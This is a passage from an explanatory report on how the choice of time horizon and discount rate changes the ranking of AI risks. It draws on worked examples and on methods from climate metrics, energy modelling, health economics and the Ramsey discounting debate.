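Neither result carries over to AI, because the climate pairings depend on how methane and carbon dioxide warm the planet and how much damage that warming does. The 1/r rule for harm C would pair 100 years with 1 percent and 20 years with 5 percent, far from the climate figures. Even within climate science, the pairing doesn't always work. Nitrous oxide stays in the air about ten times as long as methane, and Sarofim and Giordano found no horizon that reproduced its ratio of damages at a 3 percent rate, though 52 years came closest.

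Their method of matching a ratio works for two of the invented harms, but a horizon fitted to one pair can't be relied on for a third harm. At a 3 percent discount rate, the fraud is 86 percent as bad as the institution, and a horizon of about 39 years gives the same ratio. That horizon makes the catastrophe four times as bad as the fraud, but at 3 percent it is less than twice as bad.

### Spreading the catastrophe over time

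The example gives Harm B an exact date. It would be more realistic if the catastrophe could happen at any time over the next sixty years, with a steady hazard rate and the same 2 percent chance overall. If it did happen, it would still come in about year 30 on average.

To find the hazard rate, the analyst needs the link between a hazard and a probability. Write λ(t) for the hazard rate at time t. Over a short interval dt, the chance of getting through without the catastrophe is 1 − λ(t)dt. Multiplying these chances over all the intervals gives e^(−Λ), where Λ is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. The probability that the catastrophe happens is whatever remains:

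probability = 1 − e^(−Λ)

A 2 percent probability needs a cumulative hazard of 0.0202, which over sixty years is about 0.034 percent a year. The expected harm in each year is the severity, times the hazard rate, times the chance that the catastrophe hasn't already happened:

h(t) = 20,000 × λ × e^(−λt)

This comes to about 6.7 units a year for sixty years, and to 400 units in total, as before.

| Time weight | B in year 30 | B spread over 60 years | Largest of A and C |
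|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year horizon | 0 | 34 | 50 |
| 20-year horizon | 0 | 134 | 100 |
| 50-year horizon | 400 | 334 | 150 |
| 1 percent a year | 296 | 301 | 300 |
| 3 percent a year | 163 | 186 | 100 |
| 7 percent a year | 49 | 94 | 72 |

With its possible dates spread out, the catastrophe now ranks first at a 20-year horizon and at a 7 percent discount rate, where the fraud ranked first before. Its probability, severity and average date have not changed. Much of the fraud's lead came from the assumption that the catastrophe could not happen before year 30.

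Spreading B's harm around the same average date raises its discounted total, because harm moved earlier gains more weight than harm moved later loses. At 7 percent, a unit of harm in year 30 has a weight of 0.12. Moving it 25 years earlier raises the weight to 0.70, but moving it 25 years later lowers the weight only to 0.02. Anyone who discounts at a high rate should therefore ask forecasters for the whole distribution of dates, not just the average.

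At 2 percent, the cumulative hazard and the probability are nearly equal, but they differ more when the risk is large. In an example from Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of about 11 percent.

Gan's main scenario is much more dangerous. It covers the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Gan sets the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI in that period at 75 percent, following a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A safety measure that halved the hazard throughout the period would reduce the probability to 50 percent, rather than halving it to 37.5 percent.

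In the scenario, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month as the AI becomes more capable. The hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. If it stayed at 1.20 for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, so an assessment that stopped at month 15 would report a risk of about 29 percent instead of the 75 percent reached by month 18.

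Gan presents these numbers as consequences of the AI Futures Project's judgements, not as estimates, and cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median probabilities of only 5 to 10 percent. But whether or not the 75 percent figure is right, a short horizon leaves out the most dangerous part of the path whenever the hazard rises with capability.

### When severity grows

A catastrophe in year 30 might also do more damage than the same event would today, because by then people rely on AI for more things. If severity grows at a steady rate g, harm in year t is e^(gt) times as large as it would be now. Discounting multiplies it by e^(−rt). Together these give:

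e^(gt) × e^(−rt) = e^(−(r − g)t)

The analyst can therefore treat the harm as constant and discount it at the net rate, r − g. With a discount rate of 3 percent and all three harms growing at 2 percent, the totals for A, B and C are 95, 296 and 300, the same as in the 1 percent row above. If only the catastrophe (B) grows, its total is 296, while the fraud (A) and the institution (C) stay at 86 and 100. People who disagree about the discount rate may therefore actually disagree about how fast one of the harms will grow.

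The climate results depend heavily on economic growth. Sarofim and Giordano assume that a given amount of warming destroys a fixed share of the economy, so the damage grows as the economy does. When they held the economy constant instead, the discount rate that matched a 100-year horizon fell from 3.3 to 1.2 percent. That drop of 2.1 percentage points is close to the economy's growth rate in their main case, 2.5 percent a year.

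Losses from AI fraud could also grow as people get richer and have more money for fraudsters to take. If losses rose by 2 percent a year, that growth would cancel the two percentage points that HM Treasury's discount rate includes for rising wealth.

For AI, growing capability is the obvious reason to expect growing severity. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider a test that measures how often a model misbehaves. The result can't go above 100 percent, but the harm from each misbehaviour may keep rising, because a more capable model can do more damage. They express expected harm as the frequency of misbehaviour multiplied by a growth factor raised to the power t:

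expected harm = ε × G^t

Here ε is the share of test tasks on which the model misbehaves, and G is the factor by which the harm per misbehaviour grows in each period. (Fogelson and colleagues write r for this factor, but it is not a discount rate.)

Suppose a developer makes misbehaviour 10 percent rarer every year, while each case does 20 percent more damage than the year before. The test results improve steadily, yet expected harm per task grows by 8 percent a year, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. If people also give AI systems more tasks every year, total harm grows faster than that. Fogelson and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and they don't estimate how fast harm per misbehaviour is growing.

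If g equals r, growth and discounting cancel out. The catastrophe (harm B) again totals 400 units, and the institution (harm C) has no finite total because its damage never stops. If g is greater than r, later years count for more. With growth of 5 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the fraud (harm A) totals 111 units and the catastrophe 729. The institution totals 258 units over 50 years and about 8,000 over 200. Without a horizon, its total is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the damage today were a thousandth of a unit a year.

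No harm can keep growing at 5 percent a year forever, because at some point there are no more people to hurt or wealth to destroy. At that rate, the 20,000-unit catastrophe would be worth almost 3 million units after a century. An analyst who assumes that g is greater than r therefore has to say when the growth ends. If the damage from harm C grows at 5 percent for 20 years and then stays level, its total at a 3 percent discount rate is 223 units. If the growth lasts 40 years, the total is 406. The date when growth stops influences the answer about as much as a horizon would, although the analyst may have dropped the horizon to avoid choosing an arbitrary date.

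### When the end year decides

Energy researchers have a lot of experience with arbitrary end dates. They use models to work out which power plants to build over several decades at the lowest total cost, and someone has to choose the final year. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, adapted from a 1984 paper, in which that choice determines the answer. One option's yearly cost rises steadily. The other's rises at the same overall pace but swings above and below the first. The model adds up each option's costs to the end year and picks the cheaper option.

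Without discounting, the cheaper option keeps changing as the time horizon lengthens, no matter how long it gets. At a 3 percent discount rate, the swings shrink, and the cheaper option stops changing once the calculation covers about 17 years. At −1 percent, the swings grow as the horizon lengthens. A rate of −1 percent has the same effect as severity that grows one percentage point faster than the discount rate, so growing AI harms could make a ranking just as unstable.

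Combining a discount rate with a distant horizon solves the problem when the net rate is well above zero. At 3 percent, the order of the three invented harms (with B back in year 30) stops changing once the horizon passes about 67 years. Sarofim and Giordano got a similar result when they shortened their climate calculation. The discount rate that matched a 100-year horizon stayed at 3.3 percent when they stopped after 150 years instead of almost 500, but fell to 2.6 percent when they stopped after 100.

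An early end year also distorts the choice between remedies. A solar farm costs a lot to build and little to run. If the farm opens five years before the end of the calculation, a simple model counts the full building cost but only five years of electricity. A gas turbine, which is cheap to build and expensive to run, then looks better than it should.

The ranking of remedies for AI harms can also depend on the horizon. Suppose a programme costing 70 units today would prevent harm C completely. It would save 60 units over 20 years, which is less than it costs, but 150 over 50 years. A programme that cost 70 units and prevented the fraud would save 100 units over either period. A regulator with a 20-year horizon would tend to fund the fraud programme and not the one for the courts.

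Energy modellers often correct for this by crediting a plant with the value it still has at the end of the calculation. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues warn that this reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, and that a reliable result usually also requires running the model past the year of interest. Of the 181 studies they could check, only 15 reported doing so.

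## Ways to choose the horizon

The time horizon can decide which risk ranks first, so an analyst needs a reason for choosing it. An analyst of AI risks could borrow at least five methods that other fields have used. The history of global warming potential is the best documented, and it shows how easily a horizon can become standard without a good reason.

### How greenhouse gases got a 100-year horizon

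To write global warming potential as a formula, let F(t) be the radiative forcing in year t, which is the extra heat trapped by whatever remains of a pulse of gas. Fuglestvedt, Reisinger and Korecha (2023), in *Overview*, a briefing for climate negotiators, give the formula as:

GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ F_gas(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ F_CO₂(t) dt

The top integral adds up the heat the gas traps until the horizon, and the bottom one does the same for an equal mass of carbon dioxide.

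Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide at first, but it lasts only about 12 years on average. Sarofim and Giordano calculate that after a century a pulse of methane has 0.04 percent of its initial forcing left, while a pulse of carbon dioxide still has 22 percent. A longer horizon therefore adds mostly to the bottom of the fraction, and methane's value falls. These are the values from the IPCC's second assessment, in 1995, and its sixth, in 2021:

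| Horizon | Methane, 1995 | Methane from fossil sources, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 56 | 82.5 |
| 100 years | 21 | 29.8 |
| 500 years | 6.5 | 10.0 |

Methane from living sources such as cattle has a slightly lower value, 27.0 over 100 years, according to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?*

Suppose a company can either stop a leak of one tonne of fossil methane or avoid emitting 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It should stop the leak if the horizon is 20 years and avoid the carbon dioxide if the horizon is 100 years. Better science raised methane's 100-year value relative to carbon dioxide by less than half over 25 years, but switching from a 500-year to a 20-year horizon multiplies the value by eight.

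In *Radiative Forcing of Climate*, a chapter of the IPCC's first report in 1990, the scientists who introduced the measure, Shine, Derwent and colleagues, gave values for 20, 100 and 500 years as candidates for discussion, with no special significance. They warned that there was no universally accepted method, and adopted a simple one "to illustrate the difficulties inherent in the concept". A year later, scientists assessing the ozone layer added horizons of 50 and 200 years, in a chapter also called *Radiative Forcing of Climate*.

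The Kyoto Protocol then adopted the 100-year horizon. It also fixed the values at those in the IPCC's second assessment, so that later revisions would not change countries' agreed targets, as the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is a Global Warming Potential?* explains. The rules of the Paris Agreement still require 100-year values, though countries now update them.

Sarofim and Giordano suggest that 100 years may have become the usual choice partly because it was the middle of the three original horizons. They found few attempts to justify it, and they quote the IPCC's fifth assessment, which found no scientific argument for choosing 100 years over other horizons. Keith Shine, who led the 1990 chapter, wondered in 2009 whether there had been an "inadvertent consensus", in which scientists and policymakers each thought the other was content with the measure. Beef Central, a news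 site for the Australian cattle industry, reproduces his comments in *Scientific papers highlighting problems with GWP100* (2024). The industry has an interest in how governments count methane, but the comments are Shine's own.

Even with an agreed horizon, two gases with equal scores don't have equal effects. If countries meet a target partly by cutting methane, temperatures near the end of the 100 years fall less than if they had cut only carbon dioxide, as the IPCC pointed out in 2007. (GWP*, a later variant, tries to correct this by treating short-lived gases differently.)

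Calculating global warming potential requires only a consequence horizon, because the emission is certain to happen in year 0. An AI catastrophe might happen in any year or never, so an analyst also needs an occurrence window. Some of the methods below are better for choosing one of these than the other.

### Following a convention

The simplest method is to use the horizon everyone else uses. This makes results comparable, and it stops analysts from trying several horizons and publishing the one that favours their preferred risk. Sarofim and Giordano list simplicity as one reason global warming potential is so widely used.

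The main objection to using a conventional horizon is that people keep applying it in situations nobody chose it for. This could easily happen with the Delphi study's five-year window for AI risks. If a finance ministry used that window to divide a budget between fraud prevention and pathogen screening, it would be treating a survey designer's decision about how far ahead experts can forecast as a judgement about whose deaths count.

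A conventional five-year horizon would work reasonably well for voice-cloning fraud, because the losses start at once and end when the fraud ends. The analyst would need only yearly losses and an estimate of what they would have been without AI. The same horizon would count no losses from a catastrophe in year 30, however much the analyst knew about it.

Whoever sets a conventional time horizon for AI risks should specify whether it limits events or their consequences, and when it will be reviewed. Another safeguard is to publish results for two horizons side by side, as the Environmental Defense Fund's *Paper Proposes Two-Value Reporting Standard for Global Warming Potential* recommends for greenhouse gases.

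### Working back from a target date

If a policy has a deadline, the horizon can end there. In *Global temperature goals should determine the time horizons for greenhouse gas emission metrics*, Abernethy and Jackson (2021) apply this idea to the Paris Agreement, under which countries try to keep warming well below 2 °C and ideally to 1.5 °C. They argue that gases should be compared by how much each adds to warming when the temperature peaks.

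To find the date of the peak, they took 213 scenarios from ten computer models of the economy and climate. In each scenario, the global temperature peaks during this century. A straight line through the results gave:

peak year = 1943 + 68 × peak warming in °C

For 1.5 °C this gives 2045, 24 years after the 2021 calculation. The ranges below are 90 percent prediction intervals.

| Goal | Peak year | Horizon from 2021 | Methane's GWP at that horizon |
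|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 2045 | 24 years (7 to 41) | 75 (54 to 107) |
| 2 °C | 2079 | 58 years (41 to 74) | 42 (35 to 54) |

The 100-year value used for comparison is 28, which is a third below the value for 2 °C and 63 percent below the value for 1.5 °C.

This method follows the IPCC's current advice to choose a metric and its horizon to fit the policy objective, which appears in a glossary that Fuglestvedt and colleagues reproduce. In *Climate change metrics*, Zieger and colleagues (2025) had recommended plotting the climate effects of products for up to 600 years. An anonymous referee saw no policy reason for that length and suggested about 30 years for the 1.5 °C goal and perhaps 50 for 2 °C. Those numbers differ from Abernethy and Jackson's by six and eight years, so even an agreed goal doesn't settle the horizon exactly.

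A more serious problem is that the horizon shrinks as the deadline approaches. In 2035, the horizon for 1.5 °C would be ten years. With a seven-year horizon, methane's value reaches 107, and carbon dioxide's effects after 2045 are still ignored. Sarofim and Giordano point out that shifting effort towards short-lived gases near the deadline may be the best way to meet a temperature target in a single year, but it leaves every later year worse off. Abernethy and Jackson limit their claim to the years before the peak and expect governments to set new goals as the peak approaches.

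Suppose a government requires all companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers and orders by 2032. An analyst assessing AI-designed pathogens could reasonably end the occurrence window in 2032, because a release should be less likely after that. The consequence horizon should run longer, to include deaths after 2032 from a pathogen released earlier.

The analyst would need a real deadline, a forecast of whether companies will meet it, and hazard rates for the years before and after. If screening arrives in 2036 instead, four dangerous years fall outside the window. Abernethy and Jackson could draw on hundreds of scenarios that all measured temperature, but AI governance has no comparable agreed quantity.

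### Matching a discount rate

An analyst who already has a discount rate can look for the horizon that gives nearly the same answer as that rate. Sarofim and Giordano did this for methane and carbon dioxide, starting from two rates that the US government has used to assess regulations. A rate of 3 percent matched a horizon of 118 years, with the middle half of their results between 84 and 171 years. A rate of 7 percent matched 38 years, with the middle half between 32 and 47.

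Converting a horizon into a discount rate helps because people have long argued about discount rates and know roughly which ones are defensible. Skeptical Science's *Using a 20-year period for comparing methane to CO2 is a terrible idea* argues against the 20-year horizon because it implies a rate of about 12 percent. At that rate, a harm a century away counts for about one 80,000th as much as the same harm today, which few people who want a 20-year horizon would defend.

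The same check works on AI risks, such as the invented fraud (harm A) and the damaged court system (harm C) from the previous section. With a 50-year horizon, the fraud is two thirds as bad as the damage to the courts, and a discount rate of 2.2 percent gives the same ratio. A 20-year horizon gives the same ratio as a discount rate of 6.9 percent. With a five-year horizon, the fraud is 3.3 times as bad, and no discount rate gives that ratio, because any rate gives some weight to the courts' losses after the fraud has stopped.

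To do this, the analyst needs an estimate of each risk's harm over its full course, a discount rate, and an estimate of how fast the damage will grow. In the climate case, going from the lowest to the highest assumed economic growth roughly doubled the discounted damage of carbon dioxide relative to methane, which lengthened the matching horizon.

But an analyst who has all this can calculate the discounted total directly and doesn't need a horizon. Sarofim and Giordano kept global warming potential because it is simple and governments already use it. AI risk has no such measure to preserve. As the previous section showed, a horizon fitted to two harms can also misjudge a third. The method also only moves the disagreement to the discount rate, which needs its own justification. Mallapragada and Mignone avoided earlier work's restrictive assumption that damage rises in proportion to temperature,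 but their method still starts from a discount rate.

### Making the horizon long enough

Health economists usually try to set the cutoff late enough that it doesn't affect the comparison. NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should pay for, asks for a horizon long enough to capture all important differences in costs or outcomes between the treatments. If one treatment saves lives, this usually means modelling patients until they die.

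One way to choose the horizon is to extend it until the difference in total harm between the systems stops changing. Suppose a hospital compares two AI systems that read lung scans. System X misses more early tumours, which causes 1 unit of harm a year for twenty years. System Y sends more healthy people for biopsies, which causes 5 units of harm, all in the first year. After one year, X has caused 4 units less harm than Y. The two are equal after five years, and after twenty years Y has caused 15 units less than X. The gap is still 15 units after 500 years, so a twenty-year horizon is long enough.

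The consequence horizon is twenty years. The occurrence window could be much shorter, since the hospital may replace both systems after three years. Patients whose tumours the systems missed before then would still be ill afterwards.

The analyst has to know how long each effect lasts and whether the better option could change again later. In health, that often means following patients in a trial for two or three years and then extrapolating over decades, so most of the estimated benefit may come from the extrapolated years. The problem is worse for AI, because there is no trial data to start from when modeling, for example, how a court system damaged by AI recovers over fifty years.

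The horizon needed for long-lasting harms depends on the discount rate. Sarofim and Giordano calculated how many years it takes to cover 95 percent of the discounted damage from each gas. At a 3 percent discount rate, it takes 123 years for methane and 189 for carbon dioxide. At 2 percent, it takes 287 years for carbon dioxide. Covering 95 percent of the constant damage to the courts takes about 100 years at 3 percent and 300 at 1 percent, and no finite horizon is long enough without discounting.

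This method works best for harms that end. For example, it would suit a comparison of two ways to warn bank customers about cloned voices if fraudsters learned to get around both within three years. It doesn't produce an answer for a dictatorship that never falls, unless the analyst discounts future harm or has another reason to stop counting.

### Declaring a value perspective

Life-cycle assessment adds up the environmental effects of a product from its raw materials to its disposal. Analysts in this field often disagree about values, and one of their responses has been to publish several sets of assumptions and let the reader choose. The 2016 version of ReCiPe, a widely used Dutch method, offers three views, with names from an anthropological theory about attitudes to risk:

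- The individualist view uses a 20-year horizon for greenhouse gases. It counts only effects that few people dispute and expects technology to help people adapt.
- The hierarchist view uses 100 years and follows scientific consensus about which effects to include.
- The egalitarian view uses 1,000 years. It is the most cautious and counts every effect for which there are data.

Reporting both short-term and long-term results is more honest than using a single horizon that hides a value judgement. Readers who see that one product is better in the short term and another in the long term know roughly what the disagreement is about.

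An AI version could cover police forces that use face recognition to record where everyone goes. Suppose wrongful arrests cause 2 units of harm a year, and fear of being identified causes another 3 by keeping people away from protests. There is also a 1 percent chance that in year 30 a government uses the records to make itself impossible to remove, causing 1,000 units of harm a year from then on. That chance adds an expected harm of 10 units a year from year 30.

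| View | Horizon | What it counts | Total | Wrongful arrests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 years | Wrongful arrests | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 30 years | Arrests and lost protest | 150 | 60 |
| Long | 200 years | Arrests, lost protest and permanent rule | 2,700 | 400 |

The long view's total is 270 times the short view's, but a longer horizon alone accounts for only a factor of 40. The rest comes from including effects with weaker evidence. Of the 2,700 units, 1,700 depend on the 1 percent guess.

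The main weakness of ready-made perspectives is that they combine a time horizon with a standard of evidence, though these are separate choices. A person might care as much about people in 2200 as about people today and still refuse to count a harm based only on a guess. None of the three perspectives fits that person. In practice, life-cycle analysts often treat the hierarchist perspective as the default, so the middle option becomes a convention, as may also have happened with global warming potential.

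To use this method for AI, an analyst would need to project harms to the end of the longest time horizon and grade the evidence for each effect. A public agency would also have to decide whose view should guide its budget.

### When a forecast moves past the cutoff

Forecasters keep revising when they expect an AI event to happen. With a fixed occurrence window, a small revision near the end of the window can have a large effect on the score. The climate work barely addresses this problem.

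Suppose the event has a constant hazard rate and a median date m years away, meaning that there is an even chance of it happening by then. The chance of getting through without the event halves every m years, so the probability that it happens within H years is:

probability = 1 − 2^(−H/m)

If the median time to the event is four years, the probability that it happens within five years is 58 percent. If forecasters move the median to six years, that probability drops to 44 percent. A regulator that multiplied these probabilities by a toll of 10,000 deaths would then count about 1,400 fewer expected deaths, even though the event still happens eventually in this model.

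| Time weight | Median in year 4 | Median in year 6 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year window | 58% | 44% | 24% |
| 10-year window | 82% | 69% | 17% |
| 20-year window | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| 3 percent a year, no window | 85% | 79% | 7% |

The last row gives the average weight that the discount rate puts on the event. A two-year delay helps because it gives people time to prepare, and discounting reflects this by lowering the score a little. The five-year window exaggerates the change because it treats every event after year five as if it never happens.

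A constant hazard spreads the probability of the event over many years, which reduces the effect of moving the median date. If forecasters were instead sure the event would come within a year of their median date, moving the median from year four to year six would lower the five-year probability from 100 percent to zero.

Real forecasts have moved by more than two years. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In a larger survey a year later, the date was 2047. Forecasts can also move later. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group whose judgement Gan used, had a median of 2028 for human-level AI in spring 2025 and about 2030 by that autumn. The Delphi study's window closes in late 2030, so revisions of this size could move an event's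 forecast date into or out of the window.

These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and harm may come earlier or later. A two-year change in the forecast date of human-level AI therefore doesn't necessarily change the expected date of a catastrophe by two years. Someone designing a pathogen might need AI well below human level, while a takeover by an AI system might require AI well above it.

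### The dispute over near and distant harms

Many arguments about horizons for AI are really about which harms deserve attention. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ryan Calo, a law professor, responded that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality and making information less reliable. He wanted people to focus on harms that are already happening.

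Müller and Spielkamp make this case at length in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions. They object first to the forecasts. A survey of experts about an unprecedented event collects personal judgements, not observed frequencies, and they think putting such numbers into a formula hides how little is known by making the result look precise.

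Their more practical concern is accountability. They argue that a distant catastrophe costs an AI company nothing in the near term. Profits continue unless the AI escapes control, in which case they no longer matter. A company can therefore fund research on extinction and look responsible while avoiding questions about the people its products are hurting now. Those people can be identified, and a court can order the company to compensate them.

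Müller and Spielkamp also argue that basic rights can't simply be outweighed by benefits elsewhere. If a faulty algorithm stops a family's welfare payments, the family has a claim to have them restored, whatever the expected benefits of spending the money on pathogen screening. This is an important objection to aggregate harm metrics, but it doesn't favour a short horizon, because a family in 2060 would have the same claim.

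They accept that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve attention. They even describe how present harms could lead to a catastrophe: rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies can't cooperate, and countries that can't cooperate fail to deal with threats to human survival. If that is right, the five-year total for rights violations is much too low, and a longer horizon would help their case.

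People who favor longer horizons start from equal concern for everyone, whenever they live. A pathogen that kills a child in year six does the child as much harm as one that kills a child in year four, but a five-year horizon counts only the second death. People not yet born can't vote or sue, so if today's regulators ignore them, nobody else will protect them. Some protections also take years to build, so "some solutions need to be started well in advance", as the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write in a passage quoted by Müller and Spielkamp.

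On this view, poor foresight should be reflected in the probabilities in h(t) and doesn't justify a weight of zero. It is an especially weak argument for a short consequence horizon, because a forecaster who can't predict when a pathogen will escape still knows that any deaths it causes will be permanent.

Some philosophers go much further than equal concern. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argue that effects on the far future should usually decide what we do, because so many people could live then. Müller and Spielkamp reply that, on this view, even a 1 percent chance of affecting a virtually endless line of future generations would outweigh any present injustice. A person can reject that conclusion and still think that a death in thirty years matters as much as one today.

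The case for taking extinction seriously doesn't always depend on counting future generations. If there were a 1 percent chance that AI killed all eight billion people within five years, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, without counting anyone born later. A five-year horizon would include all of those deaths, so the dispute would be over whether 1 percent is a reasonable estimate. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, and present harms could easily rank higher. Extinction would then probably rank first only if future generations were counted, so the length of the consequence horizon would determine the ranking.

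## Ways to choose the discount rate

The Ramsey rule combines pure time preference and the wealth effect in one formula for the discount rate. It is named after Frank Ramsey, a mathematician who published the theory behind it in 1928.

### The Ramsey rule

Let c be a person's consumption, meaning the goods and services they use in a year. An extra pound adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's. Economists usually assume that the welfare from one more pound is proportional to:

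c^(−μ)

Here μ measures how fast the value of extra income falls as consumption rises. If μ is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if μ is 2, a quarter as much.

Now suppose that consumption grows at a steady rate g. After t years it is e^(gt) times as large, so an extra pound adds only e^(−μgt) times as much welfare as it does today. An analyst with a pure time preference of δ a year also multiplies by e^(−δt). Together these give a weight of e^(−(δ + μg)t), which is exponential discounting at the rate:

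r = δ + μg

Under one rule, the discount rate is pure time preference plus the product of income growth and μ, which measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. With μ set at 1, as HM Treasury does, the rule gives 2.5 percent. The Treasury then adds 1 point for catastrophic risk to reach its 3.5 percent rate.

### Stern, Nordhaus and the market

Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus used the same rule for climate change with very different numbers. These are the values from Stern's 2006 review for the British government and from the climate model that Nordhaus was using a year later:

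| | Pure time preference (δ) | Loss of value (μ) | Growth (g) | Discount rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |

Most of the 4.1-point gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates comes from the wealth effect, μg, which is 1.3 percent for Stern and 4 percent for Nordhaus. Pure time preference explains only 1.4 points, though people often describe the dispute as being about whether future generations matter less.

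At Stern's rate, the catastrophe ranks first among the three invented harms from earlier, with 263 units, followed by the damaged institution with 214 and the fraud with 93. At Nordhaus's rate, the catastrophe and the fraud tie at 77 units, and the institution ranks last with 55.

Stern chose his parameters on ethical grounds. He saw no reason to value people's welfare less because they were born later, and his δ of 0.1 percent only allows for the chance that humanity doesn't survive. The weakness of this method is that someone has to choose which ethical view to use. Freeman and Groom found that some accounts of welfare require a δ of zero and others a higher value, and that good evidence about what the public prefers is scarce. They consider any μ from 1 to 1.5 plausible in the UK.

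Nordhaus wanted his model to match the returns investors actually earn. If other investments return 5.5 percent a year, a government that puts £1 into a project returning 1.4 percent leaves people about £2 after fifty years instead of nearly £16. This is a good argument for choosing the better investment, as long as somebody actually invests the money and passes on the proceeds. The argument works badly for deaths, because money can't compensate someone killed by a pathogen.

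Market returns also depend on things unrelated to how much a later harm matters. Only living people trade in markets, and investors demand extra return for taking risks. Freeman and Groom attribute part of the recent gap between British bond yields and the Treasury's rate to quantitative easing, in which the central bank pushes yields down by buying bonds.

For a risk-free payoff, the two methods now give nearly the same rate in the UK. Freeman and Groom set δ at 0.5 percent, μ at 1.25 and g at 1.5 percent, which gives 2.375 percent. They subtract half a percentage point because the possibility of a rare economic disaster makes savings more valuable, leaving 1.875 percent. Inflation-protected government bonds yielded between 1.7 and 2.2 percent in June 2026, depending on maturity. Freeman and Groom settle on 2 percent.

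The methods still give different adjustments for risk. Freeman and Groom estimate that a welfare calculation supports adding 0.5 percentage points for the average public project, while market returns support adding 1.9. They recommend adding 1 point, close to what the people they surveyed suggested, for a total discount rate of 3 percent.

### Discounting years of life

The wealth effect makes up most of both Stern's and Nordhaus's rates, but it applies to money, not lives. Without it, Stern's rate for deaths would be 0.1 percent and Nordhaus's 1.5 percent. Stern's full rate gives a financial loss a century away 60 times as much weight as Nordhaus's does, but his rate for deaths gives a death a century away only four times as much.

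Health statisticians once discounted years of life anyway. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much healthy life people lose to each disease, applied a rate of 3 percent to its disability-adjusted life years. If a newborn dies who would otherwise have lived for 80 years, the discounted loss is:

(1 − e^(−0.03 × 80)) / 0.03 = 30.3 years

For an older person who dies with 20 years left, the same formula gives 15 years. The newborn's death is twice as bad as the older person's with discounting, but four times as bad without it. Discounting could therefore change whether a pathogen that mainly kills children ranks as worse than a failure in an AI-run heating network that mainly kills pensioners. If the newborn dies thirty years from now, the lost years run from year 30 to year 110, and the discounted loss drops to 12.3 years.

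The study's researchers stopped discounting in the 2010 edition, published in 2012, and have since counted every lost year in full. This suits a study that measures lost health, but a government choosing between programmes has a further problem because its costs are in money.

Suppose a programme to screen orders for synthetic DNA saves ten years of life for every £1 million, whenever the government runs it. If officials discount money at 3 percent and years of life at zero, they should wait. Invested at 3 percent for thirty years, £1 million becomes about £2.43 million, which would save about 24 years of life. Waiting another thirty years would be better still, so the programme would never start. Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin described this paradox in 1983. Discounting health at the same rate as money removes the advantage of waiting, and many health economists do so for that reason.

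The paradox assumes that saving a year of life will always cost the same and that the opportunity to save it will still be there. Neither assumption is safe for AI. If a pathogen escapes in year 10, money that the government has saved until year 30 comes too late for the people who die. Costs can also rise, because a society that values health more will use up the cheap ways of protecting it first. The consistency argument is a good reason to model costs and deadlines properly, but not a reason to think that a year of life in 2056 is worth less to the person who lives it.

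Freeman and Groom propose converting health into money before discounting, so the results depend on how fast the value of health rises. At the 3 percent rate they recommend, a year of life thirty years from now would have a weight of 0.75 if its value rose by 2 percent a year. If its value rose by only 1.5 percent a year, in line with their forecast for incomes, the weight would be 0.64, the same as under current practice. They call growth of about 2 percent an acceptable default and ask for research on the true figure.

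### Why uncertainty makes the rate fall

Nobody knows what the right discount rate will be over the next two centuries. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this uncertainty is a reason to use lower rates for more distant years. Suppose there is an even chance that the correct rate is 1 percent for ever or 7 percent for ever. The natural response is to use the average, 4 percent, but the quantities that multiply future harm are the weights, so Weitzman averages those instead:

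average weight = (e^(−0.01t) + e^(−0.07t)) / 2

The effective rate is the single rate that would give the same weight.

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 30 | 0.741 | 0.122 | 0.432 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 1.2% |

After a century, the 7 percent case contributes almost nothing to the average. Nearly all the weight comes from the 1 percent case, so the effective rate moves towards 1 percent.

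Uncertainty about the discount rate raises the totals for long-lasting harms most. At a flat 4 percent, the invented catastrophe totals 120 units, the fraud 82 and the damaged institution 75. With an even chance of 1 or 7 percent, the fraud rises only to 84, while the catastrophe rises to 173 and the institution to 171. The institution moves from last place to nearly tied for first, even though the average rate is still 4 percent.

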